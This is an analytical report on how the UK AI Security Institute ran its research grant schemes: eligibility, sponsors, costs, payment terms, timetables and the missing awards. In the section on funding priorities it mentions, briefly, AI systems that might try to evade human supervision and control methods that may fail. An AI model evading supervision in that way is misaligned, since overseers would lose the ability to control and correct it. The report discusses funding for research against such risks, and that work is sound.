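The Challenge Fund let universities outside the UK, such as those in California or Singapore, lead projects on their own, while the Systemic AI Safety Grants let researchers abroad join only as partners. My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* advertised the fund to researchers "in any country".

That made sense because many specialists in making advanced AI models safe work in the United States, and a better method is useful in Britain wherever it was invented. By contrast, a team studying British councils or courts needs to be near them.

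Companies could not apply, although a company, Newton's Tree, had led one of the systemic projects. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's website for public contracts, wrongly marked the fund as suitable for small businesses and unsuitable for voluntary and community organisations. Someone probably made a mistake on a form designed for contracts, but a charity that filtered its search by suitability would have missed the fund.

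Running the Challenge Fund without UKRI gave AISI more freedom. UKRI grants normally go to UK organisations, and a shared competition is hard to change once it has started. AISI was able to rewrite parts of the Challenge Fund after three months. But it also gave up UKRI's help with finding reviewers, and it gave up UKRI's established way of recording awards, which matters now that outsiders want to know who received the money.

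### What AISI wanted to fund

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the four priority areas in the fund's guide. In plain terms, they were:

- **Safeguards:** preventing people from misusing AI, for instance by getting a model to help with a cyber-attack.
- **Control:** keeping AI systems under human supervision even if they try to evade it.
- **Alignment:** building AI systems that aim to do what people intend in the first place.
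- **Societal resilience:** helping a society and its services to withstand harm involving AI and recover from it.

AISI wanted work on both control and alignment because it expected control methods to become unreliable once AI systems were capable enough. Safeguards, control and alignment mostly concern the AI system itself, so most of the fund's remit was outside systemic safety.

The two schemes overlap in societal resilience. AISI chose topics in this area by asking whether current or near-term AI could cause serious harm, and whether AISI could realistically track and reduce that harm. The topics it was funding through the Challenge Fund included "critical overreliance" and emotional dependence.

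Critical overreliance is much the same as the "systemic overreliance" on AISI's list for the earlier grants. AISI's examples were decisions about running energy grids, supply chains and telecoms networks, so the Challenge Fund offered a second chance to fund work on the power grid. A useful project might have worked out how long a grid's control room could manage without its AI forecasts, and which staff still knew how to make their own.

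Emotional dependence was a newer subject, and none of the 20 systemic projects was about it. AISI was concerned about systems with human-like features, including AI "companions" that people talk to as they would to a friend. Ordinary model testing is a poor way to find this kind of harm. Suppose one in 1,000 users becomes seriously dependent on a chatbot. A trial with 300 volunteers would most likely find no cases, but among 100 million users there would be 100,000. Researchers would need to follow large numbers of people for months and distinguish people the chatbot made lonelier from people who used it because they were already lonely.

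### Writing the application with the funder

Applicants first submitted an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, which briefly outlined the project and its likely cost. If AISI liked the idea, it invited a full application and assigned a staff member as research sponsor to help write it. AISI expected the applicant and sponsor to spend four to six weeks working on it together.

This arrangement spares applicants from writing a long proposal before AISI has shown some interest. The sponsor may also know about unpublished tests, or that another team is already doing the same experiment. Suppose a psychologist wants to survey users of AI companions, and her sponsor tells her that a similar survey is about to finish. She could use its results and spend her grant on following those users for another six months.

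The sponsor also makes it more likely that somebody will use the research. AISI told applicants that their work could feed into its tests of real models and its policy advice. After a project has started, a sponsor can give advice that a university team working alone would struggle to get. Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge, has David Africa as its research sponsor at AISI and other advisers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It says these advisers explain which dangers most concern them and their colleagues, and how to design experiments convincing enough for their organisations to take up.

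The drawback is that AISI helped to shape proposals that it then judged. A sponsor who has spent six weeks on a proposal will probably want it to win, and the applicant has a strong incentive to accept the sponsor's suggestions, even bad ones. Applicants for the systemic grants had to guess what AISI wanted, whereas sponsors could tell Challenge Fund applicants. The quality of help must also have varied, so some applicants may have done better because their sponsor was better.

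AISI recognised part of this problem in its next scheme, the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems safe and under human control. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) bars sponsors from the final assessment panel, to avoid "advocacy bias", and from telling applicants the result. AISI may well have had the same rule for the Challenge Fund, but the fund's public description refers only to a "final assessment" and does not name the assessors.

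Even that rule removes only the sponsor's vote. In the Alignment Project, sponsors also review the expressions of interest, so they influence which ideas advance and how applicants develop them. AISI was less involved with proposals for the systemic grants, since outsiders did most of the judging.

For technical work on safeguards or alignment, AISI's help was probably worth the risk, because AISI wants methods that work and another laboratory can usually check whether they do. The risk is greater for research on society, where the choice of question can largely determine the answer, and greatest for any project that might embarrass AISI or the government. As a precaution, AISI could have used a few outside reviewers for those proposals at little expense.

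### Would the research have happened anyway?

AISI asked for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", and the UK government said such proposals would have priority. Economists call this criterion additionality, which means judging a grant only by the difference it makes. If a charity would have paid for the same project, AISI's grant mainly saves the charity money.

The test can favour a proposal that looks weaker. Suppose one project would produce results worth £300,000 to the public but has an 80% chance of finding money elsewhere. Another would produce results worth £200,000 but has a 10% chance of finding other funding. On average, funding the first adds £60,000 of value and funding the second adds £180,000.

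Nobody knows these probabilities. Applicants have an obvious reason to say that they have no other options. A rejection letter from another funder would support that claim, but it would also suggest that the project isn't very good. The most original ideas may truly have no other options, because cautious funders avoid them, but many bad ideas will have none either.

A research council might eventually fund the same work, but a year's delay can make a study of AI models much less useful. AISI could reasonably have counted research that its grants sped up, as well as research that would never have happened without them. AISI did not say in its description of the fund how it applied the test or what evidence it wanted.

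### Demand, and new priorities in June

AISI received over a hundred applications to the Challenge Fund in its first three months, from the UK and abroad. The systemic grants had attracted over 300 in less than seven weeks. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the systemic grants had a fixed deadline, whereas people could put off applying to the Challenge Fund, which was always open.

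The lower demand should have given applicants better odds. If applications kept arriving at the same rate until the fund closed, the total would have been roughly 165. At £125,000 each, halfway between the minimum and maximum award, the £5 million budget would pay for 40 projects, or about one application in four, compared with fewer than 7% of applicants for the systemic grants. This estimate assumes that AISI spent the whole budget, which could not be confirmed.

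In June 2025, AISI changed the fund in response to feedback. It published guidance on costs, which had confused many applicants, and agreed to pay grant holders monthly instead of at the end of the project. It also revised its priorities to match its new research agenda and invited people to apply or reapply.

UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists the risks in that agenda, including cyber and criminal misuse, autonomous systems and AI's influence on people's opinions. The fund's four main areas seem to have stayed the same. Granted AI, a funding search website, has a copy of a later version of AISI's grants page that still lists safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The revision must therefore have changed the more detailed topics within each area.

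The change would have made it easier for new applicants to guess what AISI wanted, but it was less helpful to the first hundred or so, who had based their proposals on the old document.

### An early closing date

The fund closed on 1 August 2025, less than five months after it opened. The government published two notices for it on Contracts Finder, on 5 March and 3 July 2025, and both now have the August deadline. Officials last edited both notices on 27 October, but they did not add the date after the fund closed. TenderBase (2025), a company that tracks public contracts, copied the July notice eight days before the deadline, and its copy has the same date.

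The original deadline was much later, apparently around March 2026, the end of the government's financial year. Stotles' *AISI Challenge Fund Grant*, a copy of the March notice made two days after publication, gives a closing date "in a year". Five months after publication, Intelapp's *AISI Challenge Fund Grant* still showed a deadline seven months away. AISI therefore seems to have brought the deadline forward by roughly seven months, probably when the second notice appeared in July.

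Researchers had about four weeks to apply after the July notice came out. Anyone relying on Intelapp's copy would have thought they had plenty of time. AISI's June update had encouraged new applications without mentioning a closing date, which suggests AISI had not yet decided to close the fund, or at least had not set a date.

No public explanation for the early closure has been found, but the most likely reason is a new scheme, the Alignment Project. AISI first issued the scheme's rules for applicants on 30 July, two days before the Challenge Fund closed. The Alignment Project had £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. It also used research sponsors, so running both schemes at once would have made heavy demands on the same staff. AISI encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to apply to the Alignment Project.

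AISI might also have run out of money, but that seems less likely. Its timetable allowed until mid-September for a final decision on even the earliest applications, so in July it probably had little idea how much it would spend.

The Alignment Project replaced only part of the grant funding that AISI had closed. It covers alignment and control, but it was not designed for most research on misuse by people or on societal resilience. For example, a psychologist studying AI companions could no longer apply to the Challenge Fund, and the systemic grants had been closed since the previous November.

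### Who got the money?

Ministers said at the Challenge Fund's launch that successful projects would be announced, but no announcement has been found. AISI's grants page named no recipients while the fund was open, and the later version that Granted AI copied gives example projects only for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. No confirmation of an award from a university or research paper has been found yet.

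The best lead is a project grant of $124,660 from AISI that Puria Radmard and Cameron Tice reported on Manifund, a website where researchers raise money. That is a little over £90,000 at 2025 exchange rates, well within the Challenge Fund's range. Radmard and Tice received the grant before they founded Geodesic Research in July 2025.

Given the date, the Challenge Fund is a good guess for the source of the $124,660. Neither researcher is on the list of Systemic AI Safety Grants winners, and the Alignment Project had barely opened by the end of July. But their page does not name the scheme or describe what the money was for, and AISI may have paid them some other way. It supports researchers with more than project grants, and also gave Geodesic about $500,000 worth of computing time.

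If the money came from the Challenge Fund, the grant shows how hard the additionality test is to apply. Within the same 12 months, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave the two researchers $210,000 for a project. The two grants may have paid for different work, but AISI would still have had to judge whether a project would otherwise have gone unfunded when a wealthier funder was interested in the same people.

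| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months, no final figure found |
| Shortlist | 82 | No figure found |
| Awards | 20 | No figure found |
| Winners | Names, institutions and project titles published | No list found |

The record of the Systemic AI Safety Grants also has gaps, but it shows which regions and subjects did well. For the Challenge Fund, it's impossible to say whether AISI funded any work on societal resilience, or whether opening the fund internationally brought in researchers from abroad.

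AISI may have innocent reasons for not publishing a list of winners. It judged applications as they came in, so there was no single day to announce all the winners. Some projects on misuse may also be sensitive, since details of how to break a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But AISI could publish each project's institution and a general title without revealing the method. The last decisions should have come by about the end of February 2026, so AISI has had plenty of time to compile a list. It published one for its next scheme in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

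Challenge Fund awards are harder to trace because the fund is run without UKRI. UKRI gives its grants reference numbers and normally lists them in a public database. Those numbers helped to link the Leeds and King's College London papers to the systemic grants. Challenge Fund researchers have no UKRI number to cite, so outsiders must rely on them to mention the fund by name.

Government spending records might identify some recipients, but they could omit those paid monthly. Departments publish individual payments above £25,000, and a £100,000 grant paid over six months comes to less than £17,000 a month. A better option would be a freedom of information request to the Cabinet Office, which is now responsible for AISI and should be able to say how many grants the fund made, to whom and for how much.

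## How large were the awards, and what happened to the rest of the £8.5 million?

A £200,000 project budget could pay for one postdoctoral researcher for a year, plus computing, travel and some of the project lead's time. The table shows how a university lecturer might have budgeted for a 12-month study of AI in hospitals. The figures are illustrative because pay and overheads vary between universities.

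| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Full-time postdoctoral researcher (£43,000 salary plus pension and national insurance) | £55,000 |
| Lecturer, one day a week | £16,000 |
| Computing | £30,000 |
| Travel, workshops and publication | £15,000 |
| Overheads, at £70,000 a year per full-time post | £84,000 |
| **Full economic cost** | **£200,000** |

Overheads, which pay for buildings, libraries and administrative staff, are the largest item. In this example the university charges them based on the project's staff time, which is 1.2 full-time posts. The lecturer might have saved on computing, because the AI Safety Institute also offered winners "computing resources where needed". She could have given an overseas partner up to 30% of the total, but the full 30% would have been £60,000, more than the postdoc's pay.

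### The university's share

UKRI usually funds 80% of a project's full economic cost, so the lecturer's grant would be £160,000 and her university would have to pay the other £40,000.

In practice, the shortfall comes out of the overheads. Everything else in the budget costs £116,000, which leaves £44,000 of the grant for overheads of £84,000. The university recovers about half of what it says the project costs to house and administer, and covers the rest from its other income.

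AISI awarded the systemic grants on UKRI's standard terms, and the same 80% rate applied to the cost of subcontractors. If the lecturer hired a patients' charity to do £10,000 of work, the grant would normally pay £8,000.

It's less clear whether the £200,000 limit applied to a project's full economic cost or to the sum paid. UKRI often gives both figures in its calls. *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, for example, allows a full economic cost of up to £602,500, of which UKRI will pay £482,000 (80%). The AI Safety Institute just called £200,000 the "budget limit". If that meant the full cost, a university could receive no more than £160,000. If it meant the sum paid, the lecturer could have planned a £250,000 project and employed a second postdoc for nearly five months.

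The limit probably applied to the sum paid. The AI Safety Institute advertised about 20 "grants of up to £200K", and 20 grants of that size total £4 million, exactly what the government set aside for phase one. If the limit had applied to each project's full cost instead, 20 university projects would have cost the government at most £3.2 million.

The individual award values would settle the question, but none are public. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) named the winners, it published only the maximum award, £200,000, and no entries for the 20 projects have turned up in Gateway to Research, UKRI's database of grants. For the Challenge Fund, the only possible figure is the roughly £90,000 that two Cambridge researchers reported receiving from AISI, which may not have come from the fund.

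### Strict conditions for a small grant

The AI Safety Institute ruled out extensions to the systemic grants except in exceptional circumstances under equality law, which would presumably include maternity leave. If a project went over budget, the grant holder had to find the extra money.

Holders also had to tell their project officer immediately if spending differed from the plan by more than 5% of the year's funding. In the lecturer's budget, one month of the postdoc's pay and overheads comes to about £10,400, or 5.2% of the total. So if the postdoc had started a month late, the lecturer would have had to report it, and she couldn't have added the lost month at the end.

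She also had to send AISI and UKRI quarterly updates and a final report, meet with them regularly and attend workshops, which is a lot of reporting for a team with one full-time member. AISI and UKRI could suspend the grant if her updates were late or not good enough.

### Who owns the results

Holders of the systemic grants keep the rights to their results but must try to publish them and release any software as open source. This is little burden for most academics, because they want people to read and use their work.

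Companies give up more under this rule. If Newton's Tree, which sells software to hospitals, used its grant to write a new program for catching errors by language models, it would have to let competitors copy the code. The rule has an exception for anything "otherwise agreed in writing with UKRI", so a company could have tried to negotiate. AISI has not said whether any winner did.

The best guide to who owns the results of Challenge Fund work is the scheme that followed it, the Alignment Project. Its recipients also own their results, but AISI required a free worldwide licence for the Alignment Project to use the results and to pass that right on to others, instead of asking for open-source software.

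The difference matters because the Alignment Project's funders include AI companies. A university that invented a better way to supervise AI agents could sell it to most firms, but it might get nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic if AISI passed the licence on to them. Anyone can use open-source software, including a small developer or a hospital with no connection to the funders.

### Paying at the end, then monthly

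At first, AISI planned to pay Challenge Fund winners only after they had finished their research and AISI had approved their final report. It would consider paying in stages, but only case by case and after winners had completed each stage.

A university can usually wait to be paid, because it has income from students and hundreds of other grants, but a small charity often can't. A charity with £60,000 in the bank that won £120,000 for a six-month project and spent £20,000 a month would run out of money halfway through. Even if it borrowed enough to finish, it would still bear the risk of AISI rejecting the report.

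In June 2025, three months after the fund opened, AISI switched to monthly payments in arrears. It said the change would ease cash flow, "particularly for smaller organisations". If AISI paid each claim a month after the work, the charity would never be more than £40,000 out of pocket, so it could take the grant. If payments took two months, it would be £60,000 out of pocket and would use up its savings.

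Monthly payment therefore helps organisations with modest reserves but not those with almost none. A new research group with £10,000 in the bank still could not pay its staff at the end of the first month. For the Alignment Project, AISI said it might make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances.

Payment at the end protects the taxpayer, because the funder doesn't have to recover money for work that wasn't done. But AISI could get most of that protection by checking progress each month, and the original rule would have deterred some of the non-profit groups the fund was meant for. AISI probably made the change before anyone had finished a project, so few winners, if any, would have had to wait until the end to be paid.

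### When 80% is worth more than 100%

In June 2025, AISI published guidance on how much of a project's cost the Challenge Fund would cover. Its rules for the Alignment Project, issued weeks later, were probably similar. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* commits AISI to paying 100% of eligible costs.

Whether that is more generous than UKRI's 80% depends on the overheads. AISI let applicants claim no overheads, claim 20% of their labour costs, or calculate a figure for AISI to check. Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for non-academic organisations* has the same three options. In both cases, the 20% option is the quickest because it requires no extra paperwork.

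The table compares the lecturer's project with the same project at a small charity whose overheads really are only 20% of its labour costs.

| | University | Small charity |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, computing and travel | £116,000 | £116,000 |
| Actual overheads | £84,000 | £14,200 |
| Full cost | £200,000 | £130,200 |
| Grant at 80% of full cost | £160,000 | £104,160 |
| Grant at 100% with the 20% overhead option | £130,200 | £130,200 |

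The university would get almost £30,000 less from the "100%" grant than from the 80% one. It could recover the whole £200,000 if it calculated its overheads and AISI accepted the figure. The charity would be about £26,000 better off with the 100% grant, and it has no student fees to cover a shortfall. AISI's approach therefore suits small organisations better than UKRI's, which was designed for universities.

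The 80% rule could also apply to some non-profit organisations. Innovate UK's *Costs guidance for academics* lists government research establishments and not-for-profit research organisations among the bodies that may count as academic, and Innovate UK usually pays these bodies 80%.

### The missing £4.5 million

If all 20 winners received the maximum, phase one cost £4 million and left £4.5 million of the £8.5 million. That would have paid for nine awards of £500,000 or four of £1 million.

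When applications opened in October 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) still planned to follow the seed grants with "more substantial awards". But it told applicants only that it would release more information later about how to get phase two funding.

AISI doesn't seem to have released any of the remaining money. By March 2025 it was advertising the Challenge Fund at the top of its grants page, and the entry for the systemic grants covered only the 20 projects under way. In April 2026 AISI listed all of its programmes as closed on the page. It still called the winners of the systemic grants "the first 20 projects", which suggests that it had once expected to fund more, or perhaps that nobody had updated the wording.

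Phase two almost certainly never opened. AISI would have had to advertise a competition for £4.5 million, and no call for applications or list of winners has appeared in the two years since phase one opened. AISI could have given some of the 20 teams more money without a competition, but it has not announced that either.

AISI has not explained what happened to the rest of the money. Timing was probably one problem, because AISI wanted to use the results of phase one to choose the larger projects, and the first grants ran until about February 2026. By then, the programme had a new minister, the institute had a new name and the Alignment Project had become its main grant scheme. Government departments also plan much of their spending year by year, so money that a minister promises one year can easily go to something else before anyone is ready to spend it.

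The lack of a second phase matters most for projects that had just found a problem. The Southampton team, for example, could have used a larger grant to develop and test ways of stopping AI models from working out where someone took a photo. Instead, each of the 20 teams would have had to find another funder, probably one with less interest in systemic safety.

### Did the Challenge Fund use the leftover money?

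The rest of the £8.5 million may well have gone into the £5 million Challenge Fund, which opened just as the 20 systemic projects were starting. Ministers presented it as a new fund, but no public statement found so far makes clear whether the £5 million was new money.

It is unclear from the totals whether the rest of the £8.5 million paid for the Challenge Fund. Phase one and the Challenge Fund add up to £9 million, £500,000 more than the original £8.5 million. If phase one cost the full £4 million, at least £500,000 of the Challenge Fund's budget must have come from somewhere else. But if the £200,000 limit applied to the full economic cost, phase one may have cost only about £3.2 million. That would have left £5.3 million, enough to pay for the whole Challenge Fund.

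The Challenge Fund was not the second phase of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, even if it used the same money. Its awards were capped at £200,000, as in the first phase, although AISI had promised larger ones for the second, and most of its remit was outside systemic safety. AISI never publicly told the 20 first-phase winners that the fund was their route to further funding.

In summer 2025, AISI pointed applicants it had rejected for the systemic grants towards the Alignment Project, as it did with Challenge Fund applicants. It said it welcomed non-technical proposals and would consider work on data privacy if it was linked to AI safety and security. But a study of how councils use AI would still not have fitted the Alignment Project's priorities.

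### Larger grants for alignment

AISI moved to larger grants, but for different research. *The Alignment Project* reports that AISI awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average is about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic project.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants, phase one | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
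| Total | About £4 million | £5 million budget | £27 million |
| Projects | 20 | No figure found | About 60 |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Share of cost paid | Usually 80% for universities | Not confirmed | 100% of eligible costs |
| Money from companies | None announced | None announced | Yes, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |

The comparison overstates AISI's own spending, because the £27 million came from several funders. The Alignment Project started with over £15 million, and new partners and funding added £12 million. According to AISI, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, charities, and the Canadian and Australian governments.

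This probably helps explain why alignment got so much more money than systemic safety. AI companies need methods for controlling their own models, so they have a direct interest in funding that research. They have less reason to fund a study of how courts or local councils should use AI, even though the public might benefit just as much. Hospitals and councils have a reason to fund such studies, but they rarely have millions of pounds to spend on research. If AISI chooses what to fund based on which partners are available, systemic safety will tend to get less money.

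Bigger grants also made practical sense, partly because some alignment research needs a lot of computing. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for example, are using their grant to test a more predictable way of training AI models, which they need to do at a meaningful scale. At the rates in the lecturer's budget, £1 million would pay for three postdocs for two years, including overheads, and leave £250,000 for computing and other costs. A £200,000 grant would pay for a small demonstration at best.

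Large grants also save AISI's staff some work. A research sponsor needs about as much time to improve a £100,000 proposal as a £1 million one. At an average of £125,000 per grant, AISI would have needed 216 projects to spend £27 million.

Bigger awards weren't necessarily longer. AISI recommended that the Alignment Project's grants last 6 to 24 months, but that those it funded directly last only 4 to 6 months, at most half as long as a systemic grant. A university would struggle to recruit a postdoc for a job that short. AISI also refused to pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills already. Those terms favour established groups, whereas AISI had wanted the systemic grants to reach people it didn't know.

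AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, or about 7.5%, compared with under 7% for the systemic grants. It could have made many more small awards, but it chose to give more money to each winner, which makes sense if it now knew what kind of research it needed. It had started with small grants for systemic safety because it didn't yet know this, and it never made the larger ones.

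When AISI announced the Alignment Project's first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, but expected to offer further academic grants. It has not said whether any of those will be for systemic safety. Money should not be the obstacle, since the £4.5 million left over from phase one is less than 4% of the extra £120 million the Treasury announced for AISI in October 2026.

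## How quickly did the money reach researchers?

The 20 systemic projects officially started on 5 February 2025, 259 days after Michelle Donelan announced the money in Seoul. Applications did not open until 146 days after the announcement. The projects began only 71 days after the application deadline, but at least two winning teams still had to recruit researchers after the start date. The Challenge Fund's speed is harder to judge because AISI published timetables for it but no dates for its decisions.

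### The "fast grants"

The UK government called the scheme "Systemic AI safety fast grants" when it published the first guidance on 22 May 2024, but AISI had dropped "fast" from the name by the time applications opened. The original name probably referred to Fast Grants, a privately funded scheme for Covid-19 research that the economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison helped to launch in April 2020. Fast Grants aimed to give scientists a decision within 48 hours. The British scheme had no such target, and in the first guidance the government promised application details only "in due course".

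The general election caused part of the initial delay. Rishi Sunak called it on the day the guidance came out, and officials avoid launching new programmes during a campaign, so AISI could hardly have invited applications before the vote on 4 July. That accounts for 43 of the 146 days. The other 103 came under Labour, whose ministers had to decide whether to keep the scheme. AISI also had to write the rules for its first grant competition and set up the review with a different group of partners from the one announced in May.

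The table combines the timetable that the AI Safety Institute gave applicants with the dates on which things are known to have happened.

| Date | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Announcement in Seoul | 0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Applications open | 146 |
| 26 November 2024 | Applications close | 188 |
| Mid-December 2024 | Results of the sift (planned) | About 207 |
| 9 January 2025 | Detailed budgets due from shortlisted applicants | 232 |
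| Mid-January 2025 | Final decision (planned) | About 238 |
| 5 February 2025 | Projects start | 259 |
| 3 April 2025 | AISI names the winners | 316 |
| 4 February 2026 | Projects end | 623 |

According to the listed project dates, AISI met its start date. Coventry University lists its project on artificial road scenes as running from 5 February 2025 to 4 February 2026. A second Coventry page, *Systemic AI Safety via Risk Assessment of Synthetic Data*, gives the same start date and an end date four days earlier. Job adverts for two other projects also give 4 February 2026 as the last day of funding, so all 20 teams probably had the same 12 months.

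(Coventry also puts the value of its project at £253,000. UKRI's usual 80% of that would be about £202,000, which suggests that the £200,000 limit applied to the grant and not to the full cost of the project.)

The UK government had promised to confirm the winners at the end of January, but AISI did not announce them publicly until 3 April, about nine weeks late. It gave no reason, though it had changed its name and launched the Challenge Fund in the meantime, so it may have been busy. If the winners started on time, they must have heard privately much earlier, and the delay probably did them little harm. In the announcement, AISI looked forward to results "over the next 12 months", although the projects had only ten months left.

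### Three weeks to set up a project

AISI's timetable left about three weeks between the final decision in mid-January and the start date. In that time, a grant holder's university has to accept the award, open an account for it, sign contracts with any partners and start recruiting.

AISI did some of this work before deciding which projects to fund. All 82 shortlisted applicants had to send detailed budgets and paperwork for due diligence (background checks) by 9 January. They were due to hear that they were shortlisted in mid-December, which left about 13 working days, allowing for a week off over Christmas and New Year. Checking everyone before the decision saves time after it, but 62 of the 82 teams did the paperwork and received no grant.

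Contracts between partners are another common cause of delay. Seven of the 20 winning teams listed more than one organisation. The AI Safety Institute expected the lead organisation to have any necessary collaboration agreements in place when the project started. For the project on locating photos, that could have meant an agreement between Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology on who would own the results, who could publish them and when each partner would be paid. Lawyers at all three would want to read the agreement, so it would not be ready until the slowest office had finished.

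A Systemic AI Safety Grant should have been quicker to sign than a Challenge Fund grant, because it came on UKRI's standard terms, which British universities accept all the time. Challenge Fund winners had to sign an agreement with AISI instead, and AISI (2025) listed separate terms for international grants among the fund's documents. A university in California would have been reading those terms for the first time, and its lawyers might have wanted changes.

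### Hiring someone for a job that has already started

Recruitment probably took the teams more time than anything else. Suppose the lecturer studying AI in hospitals hears on 15 January that she has won a grant, and she needs to hire a postdoc. The durations below are illustrative, but none is unusually long.

| Step | Time taken | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Get the university's approval for the job | 3 weeks | 5 February |
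| Advertise | 4 weeks | 5 March |
| Shortlist, interview and make an offer | 3 weeks | 26 March |
| Wait while the new postdoc works out their notice | 8 weeks | 21 May |

The postdoc arrives 15 weeks into a 52-week project. Because AISI ruled out almost all extensions, the lecturer gets 37 weeks of research instead of 52. About £36,000 of the budget for the postdoc's pay and overheads is left over. The lecturer could ask to spend some of it on a second researcher, but she would have to find that person too. The postdoc will also start applying for other jobs well before February.

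A colleague whose postdoc's contract ends in January has none of these problems. He moves the postdoc to the new grant on 5 February and gets 40% more research time from the same award.

Something similar happened in Cambridge's project on AI in local government. The university advertised for a *Research Assistant/Associate in Ethics and Safety of Artificial Intelligence Systems* to work for nine months or until 4 February 2026, whichever came first. Only someone who started by early May 2025 could work the full nine months, so the university expected the post to be empty for at least the first quarter of the project. Cambridge added that the job was for this term "in the first instance", perhaps hoping to find money to keep the person on.

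Edinburgh, a partner in Glasgow's project on smart glasses, was later still. The University of Edinburgh's *Postdoctoral Research Associate* (2025) advertised for a social scientist or lawyer on 29 July, almost six months after the project began. The job was for six months, until 4 February 2026, which would have required a start in the first week of August, but applications didn't close until 19 August. Someone who started on 1 October would have had 18 weeks to learn about the project, analyse data or law, and publish the results.

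Edinburgh may have planned a late start for this post, since one of the suggested tasks was to analyse existing data on how people use wearable cameras, or it may have been replacing someone who had left. Either way, a postdoc who arrives four months before the funding ends will struggle to finish a paper in time, which may partly explain why none has turned up from this project.

The 12-month term also affects what researchers attempt. According to the University of Oxford's *The Parity Model*, Ruth Chang's project on hard choices is a relatively modest one-year effort that uses simplified "toy" models. Her team is working on how a recruitment AI system could flag a hard choice between two candidates and hand it to the hiring committee. The team is also building a prototype app for people facing hard choices. Both are sensible things to try in a year, but testing the recruitment system on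 real appointments would take longer.

AISI could have let each team start its 12 months at any time within, say, four months of the decision. The lecturer's project would then have finished in May 2026 instead of February, but with a full year's work from her postdoc. A common start date made it easier to bring the teams together for meetings and workshops, and the common end date meant that every project finished before the financial year ended in March 2026. Those advantages for AISI don't seem worth losing more than a quarter of the main researcher's time.

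### The Challenge Fund's two timetables

When the Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, the UK government promised in a press release that successful projects would be announced within 12 weeks, or by 28 May. AISI's own timetable did not allow for this. It set aside 12 weeks to assess an expression of interest, four to six more to write the full application with a research sponsor, and another 12 for the decision. An applicant who applied on the first day could have waited 28 to 30 weeks, until at least mid-September. The government may have mistaken the first stage for the whole process.

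AISI made no announcement within the 12 weeks. In its June update, it reported over a hundred applications but no awards, and acknowledged that people had asked for a faster process.

By then AISI had drawn up a much shorter timetable:

| Stage | First timetable | Revised timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the expression of interest | 12 weeks | 2–4 weeks |
| Write the full application | 4–6 weeks | 2 weeks |
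| Make the final decision | 12 weeks | 4 weeks |
| **Total** | **28–30 weeks** | **8–10 weeks** |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also wanted projects to hold their first meeting within two weeks of signing the grant agreement, down from four. Almost all of the 20 weeks saved came from the two stages in which applicants were waiting for AISI. Applicants also had less time to write their proposals, but AISI described two weeks as typical and allowed longer if a proposal needed more work. That flexibility matters most to newcomers, who probably benefit most from a sponsor's advice.

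There is no public evidence that AISI kept to the new timetable, under which people who applied on the last day, 1 August, would have had their answers by about 10 October 2025. The government's contracts website gives 1 April 2026 as both the start and the end of the funded work, which must be a placeholder. The best evidence is a grant of about £90,000 that the founders of Geodesic Research received from AISI before they set up the organisation in July 2025. If that grant came from the Challenge Fund, AISI took less than 21 weeks to award it. That would be comfortably faster than the first timetable, but it is weak evidence that AISI kept to the new one.

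### How AISI compares with other funders

AISI used almost the same schedule for the Alignment Project as for the revised Challenge Fund. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives a deadline of 10 September 2025 and a decision period of 5 to 19 November, 8 to 10 weeks later. AISI announced the 60 awards on 19 February 2026, three months after the end of that period.

| Scheme | Planned wait for a decision | Wait before AISI named the winners |
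|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | About 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Challenge Fund, first timetable | 28–30 weeks | No announcement found |
| Challenge Fund, revised timetable | 8–10 weeks | No announcement found |
| Alignment Project | 8–10 weeks | 23 weeks |

The last column overstates how long applicants waited, because winners normally hear before the public announcement. Still, a three-month gap suggests that some of the Alignment Project's decisions were late. AISI received more than 800 applications, and each funder could score them against its own criteria. New funders also joined before the announcement, and AISI may have waited to see how many more projects it could afford.

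Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a research programme funded by UKRI, ran a competition for much larger awards a year before the systemic grants. RAI UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023) set a deadline of 15 December 2023 for expressions of interest and a start date of 1 May 2024, 138 days later. AISI's 71 days was about half that, but the comparison slightly overstates AISI's relative speed, because RAI UK was awarding £2 million to £3.5 million per project and gave its shortlisted teams six weeks to write a full proposal. RAI UK allowed 75 days between the deadline for full proposals and the start date.

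AISI's grants are harder to compare with ordinary EPSRC grants without measured decision times for both. If an ordinary competition takes six months from deadline to decision, AISI's planned seven weeks would be almost three-quarters shorter. That would be a bigger reduction than the 53–65% the UK Metascience Unit reported when applicants reviewed one another's proposals.

None of these schemes comes close to the 48-hour decisions that Fast Grants aimed for. But Fast Grants was responding to a pandemic, and its private donors were willing to accept more mistakes. A British government funder has to be able to explain to auditors and unsuccessful applicants how it spent public money. A decision in two days would have brought the arrival of the lecturer's postdoc forward by only seven weeks, to early April, because she would still have had to wait for her university's approval, the advert, the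 interviews and the notice period.

### What a few months are worth

The main argument for speed is that AI changes quickly. AISI reported in 2026 that the length of cyber-security tasks leading models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

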